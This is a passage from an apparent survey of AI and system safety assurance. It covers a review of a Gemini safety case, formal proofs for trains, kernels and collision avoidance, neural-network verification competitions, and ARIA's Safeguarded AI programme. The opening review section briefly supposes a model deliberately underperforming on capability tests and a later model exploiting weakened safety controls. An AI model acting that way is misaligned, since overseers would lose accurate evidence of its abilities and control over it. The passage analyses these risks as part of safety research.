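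Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They first examined what the top-level claim meant and found that it did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also developed their own scenarios in which the model could cause harm, so that they would not be limited to those its developers had considered. In one, staff come to rely too heavily on the model and let safety controls weaken, and a later model exploits the weakness.

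The reviewers then searched the argument for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a particular step. Against the first premise, they cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. No stealth was needed, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss fell short of their own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

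For the second premise, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on those tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in actual use. The model might have underperformed on purpose, or it might do better with tools the tests did not provide.

Finally, Barrett and colleagues built "counter-cases", which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. One challenged the safety case's assumptions that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, and that a model under similar oversight would face the same obstacle. They argued that AI systems can produce more work, faster, than people can realistically review. Although the safety case relied on tests carried out in advance, part of it still depended on how well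 people monitor.

The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though they acknowledged that it may have been exploratory research. They also praised it for being unusually explicit, which made such detailed criticism possible. But reviewers who find many gaps still cannot show that they have found them all.

### Keeping the argument open

Another response is to keep revising the safety case after the system enters service. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose linking the safety case's claims to automatic monitors. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or if confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the software reopens the claim. Engineers then decide whether it needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. The paper implements only the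 design-time stage, so the monitoring remains a proposal. It also cites a survey that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone.

The paper's example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one radiation threshold, and above a higher one it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores its operator's commands, to prevent unsafe overrides. Monitors could check the assumptions behind this design, but those checks would not necessarily reveal the problem of who will fetch a robot that has stopped where the radiation is high. Someone has to think of that hazard first, though they could do so while reading incident reports, without watching the robot.

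Built-in limits can protect against causes of harm that nobody listed. An overspeed governor stops a lift whether the excess speed comes from a broken gear, a software error or something no engineer has imagined. The designers only had to recognise that excessive speed was dangerous. A car's emergency braking system is harder to limit in this way, because braking hard is right when a pedestrian steps out but dangerous when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.

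## Mathematical proof for conventional software and controllers

Hazard analysis produces requirements. For example, a train must never pass the end of the track it has permission to use. Engineers usually check software against a requirement by running it on selected cases. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those testers might not think to try.

Proof is a method of verification. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes verification from validation, which checks that a product is right for its purpose.

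### How the proofs work

One method is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. The robot from the previous section, which patrols a nuclear store, has three modes: patrol, caution and emergency retrieval. With four stops, three ranges of radiation and a battery that is either charged or low, there are 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The checker starts from the initial state, works out every possible next state, and continues until it finds no new ones. If any state breaks a requirement, the checker reports the steps that led to it. Abeywickrama and colleagues used one model checker to examine the robot's logic and another to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes.

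Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so 100 such variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Model checkers can group states together, but large programs can still be too big for them to handle.

Theorem proving verifies a program without listing its states. Its main tool is the invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step of the program can make false. Someone has to find the invariant and the argument for it, and software called a proof assistant then checks that every step of the argument follows from accepted rules.

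Trains and aircraft are harder to verify because their speed and position change continuously between the software's decisions, so a proof has to combine the program with equations of motion. KeYmaera, a theorem prover, does this with statements of the form [system] requirement, which mean that the requirement holds after every possible run of the system. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists KeYmaera's uses, including motorway traffic control, surgical robots and a lift controller.

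### A train that always stops in time

Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre tells each train by radio how far it may go. Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System*, analysed a version in which these permitted stretches of track move with the traffic. No two trains can collide if the stretches never overlap and every train stays inside its own, so the analysis only has to consider one train and the point where it must stop.

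Let z be the train's position, v its speed, b the deceleration its brakes provide, and m the stopping point. Braking from speed v takes v/b seconds and covers a distance of v²/2b. The train can therefore stop in time if that distance is no greater than the distance left, m − z. Multiplying both sides by 2b gives the invariant:

v² ≤ 2b(m − z)

The first of the proof's three steps is to show that the invariant implies safety. Since v² cannot be negative, m − z cannot be negative either, so the train has not passed m. If the train is exactly at m, the right-hand side is zero and the train must be standing still.

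The second step is to show that braking preserves the invariant. As the train brakes, z grows at rate v, so the right-hand side shrinks at rate 2bv. The speed falls at rate b, so v² also shrinks at rate 2bv. The gap between the two sides stays the same, so a train that could stop in time when it began braking can still do so at every later moment.

The third step deals with a train that is not braking. The controller makes decisions at intervals of at most ε seconds, and in the worst case the train accelerates at its maximum rate A for the whole interval. Its speed becomes v + Aε and it travels vε + Aε²/2. Putting these values into the invariant and rearranging shows that the controller may allow acceleration only if:

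m − z ≥ v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second is the distance travelled before the next decision plus the extra braking distance that the higher speed requires. If the condition fails, the controller brakes, and the second step of the proof applies. So if the invariant is true when the train sets off, it remains true after every decision.

For example, a train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), with b = 1, A = 0.5 and ε = 1, needs 800 metres to brake and another 60 metres for the delay. The controller must therefore brake once the stopping point is about 860 metres away.

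The first model that Platzer and Quesel built from the official ETCS specification lacked this margin and was unsafe. They found the missing conditions by attempting the proof. They also proved that a train can reach any point on the track if the control centre keeps extending its permission. Without this second proof, a controller that never let the train move would have passed verification.

KeYmaera completed the main safety proof in about four minutes, using 153 steps and no human guidance. A proof that a common type of speed regulator fits the model needed 19 human interventions and took about 13 minutes. These figures exclude the work people first had to do to build the model.

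### What the train proof assumes

The controller relies on the brakes to decelerate the train at a rate of b. If wet rails reduce this deceleration from 1 to 0.8 in the example, a train that starts braking 860 metres from the stopping point needs 1,000 metres to stop, and passes that point at about 15 metres per second. To allow for this, Platzer and Quesel assume that disturbances change the acceleration by at most u, and replace b with b − u and A with A + u. With u = 0.2, the controller would brake at about 1,076 metres. The guarantee then covers slippery rails as long as they change the acceleration by no more than u.

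A constant b is a simplification, because the braking force on a long freight train builds up gradually as the change in air pressure that applies the brakes travels along the train. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, produced a proof for the more detailed description of train motion used by the US rail regulator. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), an account of that work, reports no overshoot in any scenario the team checked. It also describes a verified method of converting the proved controller into running code, which removes another way a real train could differ from the one in the proof.

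The measured position must be right too. If a wheel slips and the train measures its position as 50 metres behind the true one, it may stop 50 metres too late. The reaction time ε must also be a true maximum, because if the computer freezes for five seconds, a train moving at 40 metres per second travels 200 metres without a decision. Engineers can add a margin for a known position error, and a separate timer can apply the brakes when the computer stops responding.

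Finally, the track up to m has to be clear. Platzer and Quesel's proof depends on the control centre knowing where the train ahead ends and on gates working properly. It doesn't cover a fallen tree halfway along the permitted stretch, which the train could hit even if it followed its controller's commands exactly. A driver might see the tree, but would have to see it from more than 800 metres away to stop in time at this speed. Fencing the track or detecting obstacles automatically may protect the train better than a driver would.

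The model also leaves part of the recovery to people. After an emergency message from the control centre, the train brakes to a standstill and waits for an operator to clear it manually.

### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 without drivers, and its developers used the B method for the software that controls safety. Engineers begin with a short abstract description of what the software must do, including invariants such as "if the doors are open, the train is stationary". They refine this description in stages until it is detailed enough to translate into program code. At each stage, a tool generates proof obligations, which are small theorems that must be true for the new version to agree with the previous one and preserve the invariants. The tool proves most of these automatically, and people prove the rest.

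The safety software came to about 86,000 lines of Ada code. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, reported in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) that the proof involved about 27,800 proof obligations and that people had to help with 8.1% of them (about 2,250), which took about seven person-months. Behm, Benoit and colleagues reported in *Météor* (1999) that neither later testing nor the first months of service had exposed a fault in the proved software.

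That result is remarkable for such a large program, although it was reported by people involved in the project. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the software was still keeping the line safe more than 25 years later, but CLEARSY sells the B method's main tool. The safety record of driverless metros is separate evidence, because it also reflects platform doors, maintenance and many other factors.

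Proof seems to have required less human work in later projects. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, describes a project with 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. People had to help with only 3.3% of the obligations, which took 4.6 person-months. For New York's Canarsie subway line, interactive proof and functional testing each took nine person-months, while turning the requirements into precise mathematical statements took 28.

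Those statements have to differ enough from the code for the proof to be useful. If engineers write a specification by copying what the program does, the proof will succeed even when the program does the wrong thing.

### An operating-system kernel and a compiler

Proofs about a program, such as a train controller, usually assume that the underlying computer system works. The seL4 project proved part of that assumption for its kernel, the central part of an operating system. The kernel controls each program's access to memory and devices. If it works, a fault in an entertainment program cannot overwrite the memory of a braking program on the same computer.

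In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including time spent developing reusable tools and methods. Testing and early use had exposed 16 faults in the C code, and the proof work exposed another 144. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

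A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, so a faulty compiler can produce an unsafe program from source code that was proved safe. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes. The work took a few person-years and about 40,000 lines, most of them proof. The proof covered the main stages of translation but originally left out some steps at the start and end.

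### Aircraft collision avoidance and certification

Proof can also help with a controller that engineers did not write by hand. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advise them to climb or descend. Its advice comes from a table too large for anyone to check by reading. A computer produced the table by weighing the estimated risk of collision against the need to avoid unnecessary alerts.

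In *Formal Verification of ACAS X* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first proved the conditions under which a given piece of advice would keep two aircraft apart. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assumed that the other aircraft flew straight and the pilot followed the advice after a limited delay. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) includes this work in its survey of KeYmaera proofs.

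They then compared these conditions with the table in a development version of ACAS X. The table's advice was safe in many situations, but in some it could lead to an unsafe encounter that different advice would have prevented. Later advice might correct some of these cases, so the team also worked out when a change of advice could still arrive in time. The comparison gave the developers specific cases to investigate, but no estimate of how often they would occur in real traffic. A rare counterexample might matter less than a more common error in the radar data.

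Aviation authorities can accept proof as part of the evidence for software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that lets an applicant use proof in place of some reviews and tests. The applicant must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and must justify every assumption. Tests on the actual aircraft computer are still necessary, because a proof about code does not show that the code works with the hardware. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus replaced tests of some individual program units with proofs.

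### Looking for faults in proved software

The best evidence on whether proof works comes from attempts to find faults in software that has been proven correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) and looked for compilers that crashed or translated them wrongly. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, and every compiler they tested failed on some valid program.

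CompCert's early versions failed too, but in parts the proof did not cover. Several faults were in the unproved code that first reads a program. Another arose because the processor description omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. After repairs, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong translations in the development version of CompCert, a result no other compiler in the study matched.

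In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that coordinate data across several computers. They found 16 faults, some of which could crash servers, lose data or return wrong answers. None was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Eleven were in the unproved code connecting the systems to the network, the disk and other software. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools, one of which could be made to accept an incorrect program.

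One of the data-loss faults occurred if the computer crashed at the wrong moment while saving its records. Tests that interrupted the whole system revealed the fault, which further checking of the protocol would have missed because the proof assumed that the saving code worked.

Verification of physical machines has similar gaps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic gripper for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for it, then checked some by proof and others with automatic monitors while the gripper ran. The monitors detected faults that the engineers deliberately introduced, but tests on a physical rig showed that some requirements did not suit the real hardware, even though they had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

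Simple models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which field trials of a robot exposed 33 faults, and the researchers reproduced all but one in a crude simulation. But they already knew which faults to look for, so the study does not show that simulation alone would have found those 32.

### The assumptions outside the proof

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls something physical. They sorted the assumptions into 14 types in four groups. An assumption could belong to more than one type, so the percentages below are shares of the 637 labels they assigned. The train examples do not come from the survey.

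| Group | What it covers | Share | Example for the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Simplifications, accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks | 53.8% | A constant b describes the brakes well enough |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults and attacks, outside tools and data | 19.0% | The track up to m is clear |
| Physical | Physics, limits of motors and brakes, starting state, timing | 18.7% | The controller reacts within ε seconds |
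| Interface and estimation | Sensors and the interpretation of what they detect | 8.5% | The measured position is accurate |

These figures show how often researchers stated each kind of assumption, not how often it fails. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin were concerned that so few papers stated what their guarantees required of sensors, since a controller cannot avoid an obstacle it does not detect. Page limits may partly explain the omissions. The survey deliberately excluded research on security and on how people interact with machines, so we can conclude little from its low count of assumptions about human behaviour.

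A useful assumption is precise enough that someone could tell if it were false. "The sensor is reliable" is too vague, but one paper in the survey assumed a maximum number of missing measurements in any run of a given length. A machine can count missing measurements as it operates and stop when the count reaches that maximum, without a person watching.

The train proof also applies only if the train can stop before m from its starting state. If the control centre moves m to a point 300 metres ahead of a train that needs 800 metres to stop, the train will pass m even though the controller brakes at once. Platzer and Quesel therefore also had to limit the changes that the control centre may make.

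Many guarantees also rest on fixed bounds, like the limit u on disturbances to the train's braking. A fixed bound doesn't show how often actual disturbances will exceed it, so Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin recommend stating that probability as well. For example, a railway could state that braking will be weaker than b − u on no more than one stop in a million, but it would have to support that number with measurements because the proof can't provide it.

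### Proofs written by AI

Most software has long gone without proof because proofs took too much work to write. For seL4, each line of C required about 23 lines of proof, and few people had the skills to write them. AI models can now write many such proofs. A mistaken proof does little harm because the proof assistant rejects it and the model can try again.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and on 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the argument themselves. The tasks differed between languages, so the percentages are not directly comparable. On an older set of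 Dafny problems that required only the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

These results suggest that routine proofs are starting to take much less work, and models released since then may do better. But the test programs were small, while a kernel needs thousands of connected theorems and a specification that fits them all. Success on short tasks therefore can't be used to estimate how much work it would take to verify another kernel like seL4.

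AI also increases the demand for proof, because it writes code faster than people can review it. Using a second AI model as the reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses the chance that a fault gets through as:

P(escape) = (average fault rate) × (average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the writer and reviewer struggle with the same tasks. Suppose the writer makes a fault in 10% of tasks and the reviewer would miss one in 10% of tasks. An undetected fault then remains in 1% of tasks if those failures are independent, but in 10% if they occur on the same tasks. Ghanem argues that formal verification can restore independence for the kinds of fault it covers, because a proof checker does not share the model's error tendencies. He hypothesizes that AI writers, defenders and testers fail together,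 and cites studies of related cases that support this.

A proof checker does not protect against a wrong specification. Suppose someone asks an AI model for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the model can prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Ghanem concludes that people should keep authority over specifications, but they still have to notice when a requirement is missing.

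## Mathematical proof for neural networks and advanced AI

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program changes the parameters until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. The resulting parameters do not correspond to rules that anyone could read. Platzer and Quesel could prove their train controller safe because they knew why it braked and could express the reason as an invariant. Someone verifying a neural network usually does not know why it produces a given result and must work through the calculation itself. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice of system as a compromise, because systems that reason with explicit rules are often easier to verify, while learned systems usually scale better.

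Many learned components also lack a specification. Nobody can say which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers train a network to find one. Researchers therefore often prove a weaker property called local robustness, which must be proved separately for each photograph. They take a photograph that the network labels correctly and try to prove that the label stays the same however the pixels change within a small limit.

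### How a verifier bounds a small network

Suppose a network decides how much a delivery robot should slow down when it strays from its path. The input x is the robot's distance from the path, from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right). The output y is the reduction in speed, in metres per second. The network calculates:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The ReLU function, max(0, x), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5, because braking harder might tip the robot over. Testers could try x = 0.3 or x = −0.7, but they could never try every value.

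A verifier passes the whole range through the network at once. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which could happen only if the robot were on both sides of the path at the same time.

One remedy is to split the range into two cases. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so they prove the requirement.

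Another remedy is to use bounds that depend on x. Over the full range, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, so it doesn't need to split the range.

If the requirement were y ≤ 0.8, no proof would exist, and a search would soon find a counterexample such as x = 0.9. On a large network, the verifier may run out of time before it finds either.

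Proofs quickly become harder as a network grows because each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of these usually never arise, because many ReLUs stay on one side of zero throughout a small input range. More of them switch over a wider range, so proofs about tiny changes to an input are much easier than proofs about every possible input.

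### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large table of advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

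In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks and built a verifier, Reluplex, to check them. One requirement was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex saved time by splitting a ReLU into cases only when necessary. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks still took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Tools in the 2026 competition had 116 seconds for each check.

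ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well because its inputs are physical quantities, which lets experts state requirements in terms of distances and angles. But each requirement concerns a single piece of advice. Proving all ten would not show that two aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and whether the pilot or autopilot follows the advice.

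The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Thirteen tools took part, up from seven in the previous year's results, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This selection shows the range of problems:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property to prove or refute | Problems |
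|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys ten rules | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A label survives small changes to the pixels | 200 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 60,000–262,000 | Estimates of a part's remaining life behave sensibly | 62 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | Commands stay close to a simple formula | 60 |
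| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | A label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines input-dependent bounds with case splitting. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

That percentage overstates what verifiers can do. Nearly a third of the problems came from the sentence-classification set, which has some of the smallest networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46% of the problems. The largest network appeared in only 18 problems, some of which involved changing a single pixel. Another set involved a robot's camera moving by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

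A set of networks trained specifically to be robust gives a better idea of how much of a network's behaviour researchers can prove. One labelled 84% of a standard set of small test photographs correctly. Researchers verified that 66% of the photographs would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 0.8% of the brightness range. For another network, trained to withstand changes of about 3%, the figures were 57% and 35%. A person would barely notice such changes, so these results are a weak guarantee for a camera that has to work in rain and at dusk.

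### Errors in the verifiers

The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. One unfinished tool had 955 of these, partly because of a late programming error, while α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers used an AI coding agent to write it in two months.

A tool with no recorded errors may still have made some. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a valid counterexample, the wrong answer counts as correct. Some problem sets therefore include properties whose answers the designers already know. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use.

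Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require neural-network verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as a proof assistant does. Until then, engineers who rely on a verifier have to trust a large, complicated program.

### Requirements for images and language

Researchers have found a partial way around the problem of defining things in pixels. For aircraft taxiing, they joined a network that generates camera images to one that steers the aircraft. The combined network takes as input the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Engineers can then state a requirement in metres and degrees and have the verifier check it for every image the generator can produce. The generator therefore becomes an environment assumption, and the proof does not cover fog or a fallen traffic cone if the generator never produces them.

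The sentence-classification problems have a similar gap. Some test whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human. Researchers produced many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists as points. The verifier then had to prove that a small network labels every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers.

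The models behind today's AI agents are far larger than any network in the competition. GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet16. Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to write down precisely what an agent must never do.

### What regulators accept

Aviation authorities have begun to consider proofs about neural networks as one kind of evidence. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, published a joint report on using formal methods for learned components. Collins expects manufacturers will need high-assurance methods to get such components approved for safety-critical functions. It also supplied the competition's maintenance problems, in which networks estimate how long a part will last. One property to check is that the estimate stays within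 an expected range for given sensor readings.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. Neither document treats a proof about a network as a replacement for the crew. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised many medical devices that use AI, mainly based on performance tests, without requiring proofs about their networks.

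### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from single networks to the effects of advanced AI on the world. In a 2024 paper called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
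- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right.

This has the same form as Rushby's theorem. The world model supplies the assumptions and the safety specification is the requirement.

Dalrymple (2024) developed the idea in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. He argued that testing AI models cannot give enough confidence, because testers try a finite set of questions and users can always find others. He wanted a guarantee of this form:

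P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p, for every C in I

Here C is a starting condition, I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. For an electricity grid, C might include the current demand, the weather and the state of each power line, and the unsafe outcome might be a blackout.

Some AI models would help experts build the world model and write the specification, and others would search for proofs, which a verified proof checker would check. Another process would train the AI system that runs the grid so that it was easy to verify. The result would be a "gatekeeper" that lets the system act only within agreed limits. People would have to audit the world model, because an error there could make the guarantee worthless.

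Dalrymple later relaxed the thesis's standard of proof by considering methods whose estimates are guaranteed to become correct only in the limit, provided that developers also train them against deliberately difficult cases. Such an estimate could still be wrong when somebody relies on it.

### If the world model is wrong

One of the competition's problem sets shows how easily a world model can differ from reality. The task is to prove that a network keeps a small drone stable. To make the proof easier, the researchers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with another network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation, and somebody still has to show that the approximation matches the real drone closely enough.

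Dalrymple proposes using models that people can read and that represent uncertainty explicitly, including uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. In the 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann adds automatic monitors that check, while the system runs, whether observations still fit the model.

Allowing for uncertainty protects against the kinds of error someone anticipated, but it forces a system to act more cautiously. Platzer and Quesel's train had to brake earlier to allow for slippery rails, and if the rails could cancel its braking entirely, no stopping distance would be long enough. Similarly, a world model broad enough to include every possible surprise might leave nothing that anyone could prove safe.

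The objection shows that the guarantee is conditional, as it is for trains. The guarantee is still useful for systems with well-understood physics and good measurements, but it is far less useful when the outcome depends on how millions of people respond to an AI system, because modellers would not know which possibilities they had left out.

### If nobody can specify harm

Dalrymple set out to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. He proposed tools that would let experts without mathematical training write specifications for their own fields. For example, a specification might limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

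Power grids partly support his view. Another set of competition problems concerns networks that predict how to run a grid. The verifier checks whether the predictions stay within limits on voltage, generator output and the load on each line, allowing for a tolerance. Engineers agreed on such limits long before they used neural networks. But the variations in demand that the verifier considers do not exactly match physical laws, so the researchers still had to simplify.

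No comparable list exists for an AI agent that answers patients' questions or negotiates a contract. A rule against deceiving people, for instance, would need a definition of deception that covers misleading statements that are literally true. People also disagree about which risks are worth taking. Ammann accepts this, and the programme funds research on how the people affected could help decide.

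The objection therefore rules out the gatekeeper as a "universal solution", as Dalrymple called it, at least for now, but it does not rule out narrower uses. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from an AI safety conference with more than 100 participants, is similarly cautious. It lists specification and verification among its priorities for general-purpose AI, but also calls for research on monitoring AI systems after release and intervening when necessary.

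### Does incompleteness rule out proof?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that mathematics itself limits what any verifier can certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. In this case x contains an input, the AI system's output and the policy that applies, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system, once n is large enough, no statement of this form has a proof:

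P(x) and K(x) > n

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose proofs that K(x) > n existed for arbitrarily large n. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the x in that proof. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, so for large n it would be much shorter than n. But K(x) > n means that no program that short can print x.

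Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity. This does not follow, because the contradiction comes entirely from K(x) > n and would arise whatever P meant. Suppose the policy requires a robot's commanded speed to stay below 1 metre per second. A checker can read the speed from the record and certify that the robot complies, even if the record includes a camera image too irregular to compress. Certifying compliance does not require proving that the image is incompressible, which the checker may be unable to do.

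Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each output has a related problem. It could not be followed in a complex case if the proof system contained no proof for that case.

The halting problem does not block Dalrymple's plan, because developers would train a particular system to be easy to verify and would not deploy it if the proof failed. A sound verifier may reject some safe systems. This incompleteness wastes effort, but it does not cause the verifier to approve unsafe systems.

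### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple also expected the practical objections that AI systems with proofs would not be competitive and that nobody would use them. He planned to answer the first with a learned controller, tested in simulation, that had proven safety bounds and still outperformed controllers without them. For the second, he planned to get an organisation to use such a system in practice.

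The machine-learning part of this plan ended before its main phase began. ARIA's web page for the £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists an £18 million award for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary AI, and marks that part as cancelled. The work would have run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*.

In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs.

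Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason for its change of direction. The original plan was partly to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do much of the proving. A separate team will attack the results. Dalrymple's leading example in the interview was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

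Neither reason shows whether gatekeepers work, because the programme dropped the experiment that would have tested whether a verified controller could compete. Progress in general AI models does not fully replace that experiment, because better models can write more proofs but are not themselves easier to verify as a result. The first applications now focus on AI-written software, which can have a precise specification even when the AI that wrote it has none.

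The revised thesis keeps the larger aim of verifying systems controlled by neural networks. One method is to train a network as a certificate, a function whose existence implies that a system is safe. Certificates are much easier to check than to find. The train's invariant is a simple one that people wrote by hand. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involved certificates of this kind for common control tasks, but those tasks had only two to six variables, far fewer than a national grid has.

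Ammann wants AI to operate in areas that now need human oversight at every step. Under her plan, a small team of people would direct the AI agents and audit the specifications and assumptions, while monitors provided extra protection. The team would not have to take the agents' proofs on trust, but she acknowledges that the plan still depends on how reliable the agents are.

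## Failure-rate calculations and the standards for safety-rated machines

A proof about a controller holds only if the switches, wires and relays around it work, and any of them can fail. Engineers therefore calculate how often such failures would leave a machine without its protection. Safety standards define grades for the result, and engineers call a function safety-rated if they have designed and assessed it to reach one of those grades.

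The rating applies to a single safety function, such as stopping a robot when someone opens a gate, not to the whole machine. The software that plans the robot's movements may have no rating. The function includes everything from the sensor to the device that removes the danger, so an excellent safety controller is little use if the relay it switches is unreliable.

Like a proof, the rating takes the specification as given. If the specification covers only the front gate, a stop with the highest rating will not protect someone who enters through the back.

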